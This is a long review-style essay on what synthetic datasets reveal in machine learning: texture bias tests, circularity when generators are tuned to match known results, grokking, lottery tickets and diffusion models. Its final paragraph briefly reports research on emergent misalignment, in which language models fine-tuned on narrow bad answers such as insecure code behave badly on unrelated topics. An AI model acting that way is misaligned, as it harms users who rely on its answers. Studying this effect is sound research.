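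The researchers attributed the preference for texture to the training data rather than the architecture. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Its shape bias was 81%. They also tested CNNs limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct category was among these networks' top five predictions 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% of the time on the repainted version. Texture and other small details are enough to do well on ordinary ImageNet, so training on it gives a network little pressure to learn overall shape.

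### What else the pictures contained

The method assumes that each picture contains one shape and one texture, equally easy to see. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that this is often false. For example, a "clock texture" is a photograph of many clocks, including their round outlines and colours, so a network that answers "clock" may have recognised the small clocks by their shape.

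The texture also covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. The circle-and-square experiment suggests that this difference in area matters, since ResNet-18 preferred whichever object was larger. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* also describes earlier work in which models answered by shape more often as the texture in the background faded. The CNNs' texture bias was also weaker in a control experiment where Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white, though the researchers found these pictures harder to interpret.

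The human scores may themselves be biased. People answered by clicking one of 16 icons, and Burgert and colleagues argue that the icons' outlines could have steered them towards shape. In a control, people told to choose by texture still showed a substantial shape bias, but they chose from the same icons, so the control doesn't rule out this effect.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested how well people could recognise the cues by asking 88 of them to name the shape in some images and the texture in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement for the cue-conflict images was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. The original study had checked that networks recognised the source pictures, but this doesn't guarantee that the cues were still recognisable after blending.

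The formula can't detect this problem because it excludes every answer that matches neither cue. Kim and colleagues note that a network identifying 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one identifying 80% and 20%.

Limiting the possible answers also changes the score. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose from all their categories, the networks named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. With a preselected set of categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with free choice and 40% with restricted choice, so restricting the choice seems to have made the networks' texture bias look smaller.

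Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 images in 20 categories, half of them easiest to recognise by shape (such as an hourglass) and half by texture (such as a honeycomb). Each test image shows one cue without a competing one. They score a network by how high it ranks the correct category among all its categories. On this scale, ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

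The lower figure is partly a result of the benchmark's design. Kim and colleagues chose categories whose cues both people and networks could recognise and aimed for a balance between shape and texture, which pushes a typical network's preference towards one half. They also validated the benchmark by checking that it agreed with their expectations, for instance that training designed to encourage the use of shape would raise shape preference. Unlike cue conflict, their benchmark showed this increase for all five families of training methods. The validation therefore depends on those expectations being correct.

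### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time instead of putting features in conflict. They used 800 ordinary photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from a list of written category names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

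| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended most on local shape (the form of an object's parts) and not especially on texture. The same architecture with a modern training recipe was much less fragile. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions, came closest to people. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture. When they trained ResNet-50 on medical images, it relied more on colour, and when they trained it on aerial and satellite images, it relied more on texture.

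These percentages are comparable only if each treatment does a similar amount of damage, but the researchers' measurements suggest that the shuffle damages shape more than the filter damages texture. The 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the original score for shape, while a filter almost identical to the one in the experiment left 52% of the score for texture. A network that relied equally on both features would therefore probably lose more from the shuffle. Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet.

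In July 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the treatments on a common scale. They described each picture with a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network, and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

1 − J(treated pictures) / J(original pictures).

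If a treatment lowers J from 4 to 1, for example, the index is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and smoothly warped them to weaken shape, each at many strengths. They then compared accuracy at equal values of the index. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping, which reverses the 2025 conclusion.

The matching may not be the main reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the treatments. At one typical strength of each treatment, before any matching, ResNet-50 already kept less accuracy under the blur (64%) than under the warping (72%), as did three of the other four CNNs. Warping bends an object but leaves its parts connected, whereas shuffling takes it apart, so the two may test different things even though both are described as tests of shape. The index also depends on the measurements behind it.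 If these are less sensitive to lost fine detail than people or networks are, the index will understate how severe a blur is. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion holds only for these treatments, models, pictures and measurements.

Cue-conflict tests show which cue a network follows when two disagree, while suppression tests show how much worse it performs without one of them. These are separate questions, though the debate often merges them. A network could follow texture in a conflict and still need shape to classify ordinary photographs.

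The original observation still holds in a limited form. On those 1,200 images, CNNs trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture's category, while people mostly chose the shape's. The size of the gap depends partly on textures that filled the picture and contained small shapes of their own, so it doesn't cleanly measure reliance on either cue. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the bias to the training data, and that explanation has held up better than the popular claim that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture. Their retrained ResNet-50 and the medical and satellite results support it. Hermann and Lampinen's CNNs even favoured shape over texture when both predicted the label equally well.

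It is still unclear which feature CNNs need more for ordinary photographs, because the answer has changed with the treatment. Researchers could find out how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of treatment by applying the shuffle and the edge-preserving filter at many strengths and comparing them with the blur and the warping on the same damage index.

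## What is wrong with a dataset tuned to reproduce known results?

Kim and colleagues validated their benchmark partly by checking that it gave the results they expected. A designer of synthetic data can go further and keep changing the generator until the expected result appears. For example, a designer who wants a dataset that resembles photographs, and knows that CNNs beat MLPs on photographs, could increase the maximum shift until CNNs beat MLPs on the new dataset too. That match would not show that the dataset resembles photographs, because the designer tuned the shift to produce it.

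Suppose a known effect has a particular cause in real data, and the designer of a synthetic dataset wants to know whether the dataset shares that cause. If the designer adjusts the settings until the effect appears, and the generator is flexible enough to produce it, then the effect will appear whether or not the dataset shares the cause. Seeing the effect is therefore no evidence either way.

An effect is a calibration result if the designer used it to choose the settings, and a held-out result if it played no part in that choice.

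### How much a match is worth

Under Bayes' rule, seeing E multiplies the odds that the dataset shares the real cause by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing E if the dataset shares the cause, divided by the probability of seeing it if the dataset doesn't. For a calibration result from a fully flexible generator, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. If the probabilities for a held-out result were 0.8 and 0.3, someone who initially gave a shared cause a probability of 0.5 should raise it to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73.

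Most generators aren't fully flexible, but trying many settings has nearly the same effect. Suppose a dataset without the real cause has a 10% chance of showing E at any one setting. If the designer tries 20 settings with independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows E is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The table gives the probability that the dataset contains the real cause, for a reader who starts from 0.5 and learns only that E appeared at least once. It assumes that a dataset with the real cause always shows E.

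| Settings tried | Chance of E without the real cause | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.01 | 0.50 |

Reproducing the known results at the first setting tried is strong evidence for a dataset, but reproducing them at one of 20 settings is almost none. A reader who sees only the final settings can't tell how many were tried. Neighbouring settings usually give similar results, so 20 small adjustments amount to fewer than 20 independent tries, but it is hard to say how many fewer.

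On MNIST-1D, the CNN's lead over the MLP is a calibration result, at least in its direction, because Greydanus designed the dataset to separate the two. Double descent was not a design goal, so it is probably a held-out result, but it is weak evidence because it also appears in data with no spatial structure. Suppose the probability of seeing double descent is 0.95 if the dataset contains the real cause and 0.9 if it doesn't. Seeing it then raises a belief of 0.5 that the dataset contains that cause to only 0.51. A match is strong evidence only if the effect is both held out and unlikely to appear without the real cause.

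### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long had a similar dispute about theories. A theory accommodates a fact if its author built it to fit that fact, and otherwise it predicts the fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the 1840s that a theory can't predict a surprising result correctly by chance, while John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant.

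Later philosophers cared less about when a fact became known than about whether the theorist had used it to build the theory. A fact that was not used this way is "use-novel". For example, astronomers knew of an oddity in Mercury's orbit before general relativity existed, but Einstein did not use it to build the theory, so it could still count in the theory's favour.

John Worrall, who did much to develop this idea, separates a theory's core from its free parameters, the numbers the core leaves open. One of his examples is the wave theory of light. When sodium light passes through two slits, it makes light and dark bands, which a physicist can use to calculate its wavelength. The bands support that wavelength if light is a wave, but they don't show that light is a wave, because the physicist chose the wavelength to fit them. A second experiment, in which the wavelength is already fixed, tests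 the whole theory.

A generator's design corresponds to the core, and its settings correspond to the free parameters. On Worrall's view, a calibration result supports the chosen settings over other settings of the same generator, but does not support the design.

Some philosophers went further and claimed that a fact can never support a hypothesis built to fit it. Colin Howson gave a counterexample. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, replacing each one before the next draw, and 600 are black. The hypothesis that about 60% of the tickets in the urn are black was built to fit the data, yet the data support it very well.

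Mayo (2014) calls this kind of test "use-constructed". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she tells good cases from bad ones by asking whether the hypothesis would have fitted the data even if it were false. The urn hypothesis would not have, since an urn with 30% black tickets would have led to a different hypothesis. But a designer who tunes a dataset until E appears will get E even if the dataset lacks the real cause. This guaranteed success makes the evidence worthless, and using a fact twice does no harm without it.

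### Tuned climate models

Climate scientists face the same problem. Their models contain quantities that nobody can measure well, such as how strongly aerosols (small airborne particles) change the planet's energy balance. Modellers commonly set these quantities so that the model reproduces past temperatures. Many of them think those temperatures then can't also count as evidence for the model.

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that the same data can be used both to tune a model and to confirm it. A model with an unknown parameter is a family of specific models. The probability that the family gives to the data is an average over its members, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. The data can therefore pick out the best members of a family and also favour one family over another. They discuss a study by Harvey and Kaufmann in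 which one family included both natural and human influences on the climate, and the other only human ones. The temperature record halved the plausible range for the aerosol effect and favoured the first family, which supplied all the best-fitting models.

The same reasoning can apply to synthetic data. Suppose two generators represent rival accounts of how photographs get their structure, and each has 20 equally plausible settings. CNNs beat MLPs at 18 settings of the first generator and at 2 settings of the second. Although a designer could tune either generator to show the CNN's advantage, the probability of that advantage before tuning is 0.9 under the first account and 0.1 under the second. Finding the advantage in real photographs therefore favours the first account by nine to one. A strict ban on counting calibration data would exclude this evidence.

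Worrall's rule does hold in some cases, and Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, give an example. Two rules for predicting z from x and y are

z = ax + by + c and z = dx + ey² + f.

The two rules each have three free numbers, so three observations are enough to fix them. Suppose z is 6 when x = 1 and y = 2, 8 when x = 2 and y = 3, and 12 when x = 2 and y = 4. The first rule becomes z = −2x + 4y and the second z = (−6x + 4y² + 32)/7, and both fit perfectly. If all choices of the free numbers were equally plausible beforehand, the three observations don't change how probable each rule is. A fourth observation, z = 10 at x = 3 and y = 4, decides in favor of the first rule, which predicts 10, while the second predicts about 11.1.

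Gerhard Schurz, whose analysis they discuss, found that in all of Worrall's own examples, the theory could have fitted any possible data equally well. The same problem arises with a generator if its designer could also have tuned it to show the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues proved that this is often possible for error curves in minimum-norm regression beyond the threshold. A designer can also reverse many feature preferences by amplifying the other feature. In these cases the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

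Steele and Werndl's defence of calibration data also depends on the average over all plausible settings, but a designer who stops at the first success may know about very few of them. And it doesn't allow anyone to update twice on the same fact. In their example, a detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an expensive earring at the crime scene can't then cite the earring as a further reason for suspicion. Similarly, a designer who thinks a generator is realistic because CNNs do well on it can't count that success as new support.

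Frisch (2014) argues in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* that climate modellers can't avoid tuning, but that under certain conditions a successful prediction supports a model more than a fitted observation does. This justifies treating held-out results differently from calibration results, even if calibration results sometimes count as evidence.

### A method with no advantage that wins anyway

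In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) deliberately tuned a simulation to find out how misleading tuned data can be in practice. They invented a prediction method called AINET, which modifies the elastic net, a standard form of regression, using importance scores from a random forest, another standard method. They expected no benefit on the data they planned to simulate, although the idea sounds sensible.

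The plan, registered in advance, compared AINET with four established methods across 128 scenarios that differed in sample size, number of variables and other properties. As expected, AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net and no better than ordinary logistic regression.

They then changed the generator so that only a few variables mattered and one effect was nonlinear. With these changes, AINET beat logistic regression when there were few cases per variable. It still barely improved on the elastic net, so they dropped the elastic net from the comparison. Finally, they reported only the scenarios with few cases per variable, and AINET appeared to improve on well-known methods.

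Pawel and colleagues show that a researcher could easily defend each step. The researcher could say that the three remaining competitors still cover a range of flexibility, that journals want concise results, and that they designed AINET for data with many variables.

The numbers in the final comparison are genuine, since AINET does outperform logistic regression on data of that kind. Readers are misled only if they assume that the researchers chose the conditions before seeing the results. Simulations are especially prone to this problem because rerunning one under new conditions takes almost no effort.

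Pawel and colleagues don't object to adjustment itself, which is often how researchers learn when a method works. Adjustment misleads mainly when researchers report only the runs that turned out as they hoped, which they may do without realising it. The same is true when comparing architectures. Someone who increases the shift until the CNN wins learns how much shift gives a CNN an advantage, which is useful if the paper also reports the settings where the CNN lost.

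### A dataset fitted to nine scores

A more openly tuned dataset comes from research on causal discovery, which aims to work out from data alone which of two variables causes the other. Given the altitudes and temperatures of many cities, for instance, a method should identify altitude as the cause. The only widely accepted collection of real examples, the Tübingen dataset, has just 108 pairs of variables. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) introduces a synthetic dataset to supplement it.

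Their generator makes each pair by drawing values for a cause and a hidden influence, then putting both through a function to get the effect. The function comes from one of eight families, such as linear, exponential or logarithmic, and the distributions of the cause and the hidden influence each have one of three shapes. That gives up to 72 combinations, and a set of weights determines how much each one counts in the finished dataset.

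Brogueira and Figueiredo ran nine existing causal-discovery methods on the different combinations. They then chose the weights that brought the nine scores close to the same methods' scores on the Tübingen pairs. In symbols, they minimised

‖Aw − b‖² + ‖w‖,

where A contains the scores on each combination, b the real scores and w the weights, which can't be negative and must sum to 1. The second term discourages solutions that put nearly all the weight on a few combinations.

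They acknowledge the "clear circularity" of using the resulting match as evidence that the dataset is realistic. As a check, they fitted the weights to eight methods at a time and measured how well the dataset reproduced the ninth's score. They also compared their dataset with four older synthetic ones. The table gives the average difference from the nine real accuracies. The first row comes from the scores they list for the generator before weighting.

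| Dataset | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| New generator, before weighting | about 8 |
| New generator, weights fitted to all nine methods | 2.6 |
| New generator, tested on the method left out | 5.2 |
| CE-Cha, the closest of the older datasets | 7.4 |
| The other three older datasets | 8.8 to 18.4 |

About half of the improvement remains in this check. On AUROC, which also accounts for a method's confidence in each answer, the gap for the left-out method is about 8 points, no better than the roughly 7 points before weighting.

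The match with all nine methods is also closer than it should be. With only 108 real pairs, each method's accuracy has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. Even data generated by exactly the same process as the real pairs should miss the real scores by nearly 4 points on average. The gap here is only 2.6 points, which suggests that the weights partly fit chance features of these pairs.

Leaving out one method is a fairly easy test, because some of the methods behave alike. EMD, IGCI, RECI and SLOPE all get around 90% of exponential and logarithmic pairs right and around 60% of linear ones. When the researchers leave out one of these four, they still fit the weights to three methods that behave like it. A method called bQCD behaves differently. Even when the fitting included bQCD, its AUROC was 61% on the synthetic pairs and 73% on the real ones. Because the tuning can fail in this way, its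 successes are somewhat informative.

It is less clear that the agreement supports the general conclusion Brogueira and Figueiredo draw from it, that researchers should treat causal-discovery data as exchangeable and not assume that they are independent. Observations are exchangeable if their order doesn't matter, but they can still be related through a shared unknown, such as which of two urns a set of balls was drawn from. The comparison favors the exchangeable data because the older datasets had no weights fitted to the Tübingen scores. A fairer test would include a second generator that assumes independence and is tuned in the same way.

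Datasets can also give the same scores for different reasons. IGCI's accuracy on the real pairs is 65%. It would also be about 65% on a dataset with one exponential pair for every five linear pairs, or on a dataset with one logarithmic pair for every five piecewise linear pairs, even though these two datasets share no type of function. Matching nine scores at once rules out many such mixtures, but many others remain because there are up to 72 weights to choose. The researchers point out that their randomly generated pairs look quite different from the real ones.

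They also report that SynthNN, a neural network trained only on the synthetic pairs, reached an average accuracy of 67% on the real pairs, in the middle of the field, and they present this as further validation. This is a more demanding test, since a network that learned from unrealistic pairs would probably do badly on real ones. But they say in a footnote that they chose the weight penalty and its strength to optimise SynthNN's results. Such a small adjustment may not have raised the score by much, but it makes SynthNN's accuracy partly a result of calibration.

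### Reasons to calibrate anyway

Designers still have good reason to calibrate. If CNNs and MLPs score the same on a dataset, nobody can use it to study why they differ, so the designer has to find settings at which a difference appears. Failed calibration is also informative, because if E never appears at any plausible setting, the dataset probably lacks something important and looking there for the cause of E would waste time. Steele and Werndl add that a ban on calibration would stop scientists from refining their models in response to observations, which is a normal part of all sciences.

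A second defence is that reproducing an effect is only the start of an investigation. Greydanus recommends following it with ablations, experiments that remove one thing at a time to find the cause. He took this approach with lottery tickets, the small subnetworks left after a researcher deletes most of a trained network's weights and resets the rest to their starting values. Earlier work had found that lottery tickets can match or beat the full network when retrained.

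After reproducing the lottery ticket effect on MNIST-1D, Greydanus tested a ticket on altered signals. The ticket kept its advantage when every signal was reversed, which keeps neighbouring points together. Shuffling the points reduced this advantage much more, so part of it seems to depend on spatial structure. The effect was already known, but reproducing it did not guarantee this pattern, so the pattern is a held-out result.

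This is a good reason to build small datasets, but it doesn't fully answer the circularity argument. An ablation finds what causes an effect in the synthetic data, but the effect may have a different cause in real data. For instance, label noise and missing features can each produce a double descent peak. Someone who tuned a noisy generator to match a real curve would see the peak vanish when they removed the noise. They would then conclude that noise caused the real peak, even if missing features did. The ablation is informative about real data only if the effect has the same cause in both datasets. Calibration can't establish that, but repeating the ablation on real data could.

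Some known effects may not be worth reproducing. In *Position*, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that there is little evidence that many prominent effects appear in real applications. Their examples include double descent, lottery tickets and grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. If they are right, a dataset could reproduce one of these effects through its true cause and still do little to help us understand networks in practice.

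Some synthetic datasets avoid the circularity problem because nobody presents them as copies of real data. Garnelo and Czarnecki investigated why Claude Opus 4.6 is bad at classifying the rows of a table. To test the popular explanation that the classes overlap, they generated noise-free tables in which a linear boundary separates the classes perfectly, however many columns there are. The model still failed as the number of columns grew, so overlap can't be the whole explanation.

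They suspected that the number of columns was the problem, and on 31 benchmark datasets the language model did get worse as columns were added. But datasets with more columns might also differ in other ways. To rule this out, they took simple two-column datasets and used random linear combinations to spread them over as many as 64 columns, which adds no information. The standard methods did as well as before or better, while the language model rapidly got worse. This experiment tests whether extra columns are enough to cause the failure, so the artificial datasets don't need to resemble real ones.

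## Have synthetic datasets revealed behaviour not already seen in real data?

If an effect first appears on synthetic data, researchers cannot have tuned the generator to reproduce it, so the circularity problem does not apply. The effect may still be a quirk of that data unless someone also finds it in real photographs or text.

### Grokking

The best-known effect of this kind comes from arithmetic tables. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts. If that number is 5, then 3 + 4 = 2, and 3 / 4 = 2 because 4 × 2 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 3. They used 97, which gives 97 × 96 = 9,312 division questions, since nothing can be divided by zero. They trained on a random half of the questions and tested on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol with no internal structure,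 so the network started with no information that 4 comes after 3.

A transformer with about 400,000 weights got nearly all the training questions right in fewer than 1,000 steps. It barely generalised to the test questions before step 100,000, and its accuracy on them came close to 100% only after nearly a million steps. Power and colleagues named this delayed jump "grokking".

Researchers already knew of a milder effect, double descent during training, and the test loss in the division experiment also rose until about step 100,000 before falling. But it was new for accuracy to climb from chance to near-perfect so long after the network had fitted its training set. The designers had not built this delay into the data, since a multiplication table does not determine how long a network will take to generalise from it.

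Power and colleagues chose training conditions that made the delay look dramatic. The million-step run used no weight decay, and they say this was to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They used weight decay in most of their other experiments, and it more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other changes they tried. Long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest one that worked. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together. In a related task, combining reorderings of five objects, when the training set was between 25 and 30% of the data, each percentage point removed lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long.

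The effect is easy to reproduce on the same kind of data. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces it with addition modulo 97, again training on half the table.

Grokking has been much harder to produce with real data. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but describes the effect as relatively weak and the set-up, which used unusually large starting weights, as slightly non-standard. Chou and colleagues later re-examined the handwritten-digit example and concluded that it was spurious. Under that training recipe, the network's internal representation of the digits got worse early in training, which produced the apparent delay. On modular addition, by contrast, the representation improved slowly from the start, but the final layer fitted the training examples too quickly to make use of the improvement.

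### Searching for grokking in language models

Language models see most of their training text only about once, so the original definition of grokking does not directly apply to them. Two studies redefined grokking in different ways and then looked for it.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten versions of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's error on it settled at a low level. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each version to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, coding and general questions. They concluded that grokking of the original kind, in which a model memorises most passages together and later improves sharply on most test questions, "cannot be found" in this training run.

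They did report what they call local grokking. They grouped passages by when the model memorised them and test questions by when it began to consistently answer them correctly, then matched the groups by text similarity. In the matched pairs, test accuracy jumped some time after the error on the passages had levelled off.

Part of this pattern follows from the sorting. The model starts to get all the questions in a group consistently right at the same point, so the group's accuracy has to rise there. Li and colleagues also concentrated on passages memorised early, which leaves more time for a later jump. The sorting doesn't explain why the passages memorised later had longer delays, but the example they plot has only four pairs, all from mathematics. "Memorised" is also a doubtful label, since they acknowledge that the error can settle before the model has seen some of the text, and a low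 error on unseen text is normally a sign of generalisation.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by testing grammar. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they checked whether the models gave a correct sentence, such as "Paula references Robert", a higher probability than its incorrect counterpart, "Paula reference Robert". They then divided the sentence pairs by whether the key phrase ("Paula references" or "Paula reference") appeared word for word in the training text. If the models learned individual phrases first and the rule only later, accuracy should rise earlier on the pairs whose key phrase appeared.

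Only 6 of the 67 grammar tests were suitable, because the models learned many of the others too early or not at all. In five of the six, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on the exposed phrases than on the unexposed ones. The sixth showed no delay. Delays this long were rare when the researchers divided the same sentence pairs at random into groups of the same sizes.

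The random groups rule out chance and group size as explanations, but not word frequency. Phrases that occur word for word on the web probably contain more common words, and a model may learn those sooner whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. Muckatira and colleagues also counted a phrase as exposed if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so early in training the models had not yet seen some of the "exposed" phrases. Even if the explanation is right, the gap is only a few hundred steps between two rising curves, whereas in the original form of grokking a network fits its training set almost perfectly but performs at chance on everything else for 100,000 steps. Synthetic data did reveal something new with grokking, but there is still no convincing example of that original form in ordinary training on real data.

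### What survives when most weights are gone

By contrast, researchers found lottery tickets on ordinary image datasets before MNIST-1D existed. They usually find one by deleting a network's smallest weights over many rounds of training. MNIST-1D may have added an explanation of why the remaining small network does so well.

The tests on reversed and shuffled signals suggested that part of a ticket's advantage on MNIST-1D depends on spatial order. Greydanus also gave new random starting weights to a ticket with 92% of its weights deleted. The ticket still beat the full network, contrary to the findings of the original study of lottery tickets. The advantage must therefore come at least partly from which connections survive, not only from their original starting weights.

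Greydanus then counted how often surviving weights in the first layer were next to each other. If 8% of the weights survived at random, a surviving weight's right-hand neighbour would also survive about 8% of the time, but neighbours survived together far more often than that. A unit whose remaining weights are neighbours responds to a short stretch of the signal, like a filter in a CNN. The deletion procedure uses only the size of each weight, not which points are neighbours, so the network must have learned this structure from the data. Greydanus next wanted to show that large lottery tickets also develop local connections.

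Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, found this on real photographs within months. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and deleted 30% of the remaining weights in each round. After 13 rounds only about 1% of the weights were left (0.7¹³ ≈ 0.01), but accuracy had risen from under 9% to over 12%, where guessing among the 1,000 categories would give 0.1%. Each important unit's surviving connections were mostly to pixels close together, and units in different places had similar patterns, a structure partly resembling convolution.

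Two further experiments show that this structure appears only when the network has enough examples and a task with a pattern it can learn. When Pellegrini and Biroli reduced the training set, the benefit of deleting weights shrank and eventually vanished, and the surviving connections looked random. They also merged the 1,000 categories into ten, either by meaning (dogs, devices and so on) or arbitrarily. Local connections appeared with the meaningful categories but not with the arbitrary ones, although the pictures were the same.

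The results on MNIST-1D and ImageNet therefore agree, and the synthetic result came first. But earlier in 2020, Neyshabur had already trained fully connected networks on real images with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, and found that the remaining weights were local. MNIST-1D added the link to lottery tickets and a way to test it in minutes. Pellegrini and Biroli do not cite MNIST-1D, so they appear to have found the same result independently, without setting out to test its prediction.

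Synthetic data contributed more directly to the next step. Ingrosso and Goldt had found that fully connected networks develop local filters on artificial images with sharp edges, but not on Gaussian images with the same covariance. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024), they worked with Redman, Wang and colleagues to test whether the same cause explained the local filters that emerge from photographs. The team made a Gaussian copy of the small ImageNet pictures with the same covariance and repeated the deletion procedure, and this time the surviving connections were scattered rather than local.

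They also measured the kurtosis of the inputs to the network's first-layer units. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher for one with a sharper peak and heavier tails. It rose almost steadily as they deleted small weights on the original photographs, but not when they deleted weights at random. The experiments with copied images and with deletion used only three networks per condition, but the difference was clear. In this case, an experiment on synthetic images suggested a cause, and a later experiment on photographs could have disproved it.

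Greydanus also used MNIST-1D to study pooling, a step in many CNNs that merges neighbouring outputs into one value, such as the largest. Greydanus had seen no evidence on whether pooling helps a network learn from fewer examples, and found that it helped when the training set was small. The effect with large training sets is unclear, because the paper's main text puts it close to zero while a figure caption describes it as harmful. Greydanus suggests that pooling is a mediocre assumption that is better than nothing when data are scarce but too restrictive when they are plentiful. This explanation is plausible and easy to test on photographs, but the paper reports no such test.

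### When a leopard becomes a wolf

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step. It can also alter an existing picture by removing noise that has been added to it. With a little added noise, the result is almost the same picture, and with a lot it is a completely different one. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) studied how the result changes between these extremes.

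One study used a version of the Random Hierarchy Model, in which a class label expands into parts and each part into smaller parts, to calculate what a perfect denoiser would produce from a noisy example. As the noise increases, small details change gradually, but the class almost always stays the same up to a threshold, where the chance of keeping it drops suddenly. Beyond the threshold, the denoised example can belong to a different class and still contain details of the original.

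A simpler tree shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose every part consists of three smaller pieces and survives the noise if at least two of them do. If each piece survives independently with probability p, the part survives with probability 3p² − 2p³. Starting from p = 0.6, the probability rises to 0.65 one level up, then to 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97 at the fifth level. Starting from p = 0.4, it falls to 0.03 by the fifth level. A moderate change in how many details survive therefore almost completely determines whether the class survives, and the transition gets sharper as the tree gets deeper.

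Sclocchi and colleagues compared this with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. They added noise to pictures for part of a 1,000-step process, ran the process in reverse to generate new pictures, and passed the originals and the new pictures through a separate CNN. Around the halfway point, the similarity of the CNN's final outputs, which represent the class, dropped sharply. The similarity of the early layers' outputs, which represent small details, changed more smoothly, and beyond the drop it was the highest of any layer's. In one example, a leopard turned into a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears. An earlier study had reported that only large-scale features survive heavy noise, so the result was new for real pictures as well as synthetic ones.

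It was not a prediction made in advance, though. The same paper presents the experiments on photographs before the theory, and Sclocchi and colleagues describe the synthetic model as reproducing what they saw. The sudden change of class is weak evidence that pictures are hierarchical, because a diffusion model shows a similar switch on data made of a few separate Gaussian clusters. The surviving details are better evidence, because Sclocchi and colleagues show that such clusters cannot reproduce them.

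### Orbits and misaligned models

Sometimes a synthetic dataset is useful because the true rule is known exactly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict them very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should do this well, since Newton's law of gravity gives the force. The transformer did badly, and when the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got different wrong laws for different samples of solar systems.

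The orbits were simulated using Newton's law, but that doesn't determine whether a transformer will use the law to predict them. Its failure to do so was therefore a real finding, although a familiar kind, since networks that classify cows by the grass behind them also predict well for the wrong reason. One clear counterexample is enough to show that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, but it doesn't show how often large language models have the same problem.

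*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* describes a dataset from May 2026 for studying emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The dataset is a grid of topics (such as medicine) and tasks (such as giving advice or summarising). In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, bad behaviour spread more strongly to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic.

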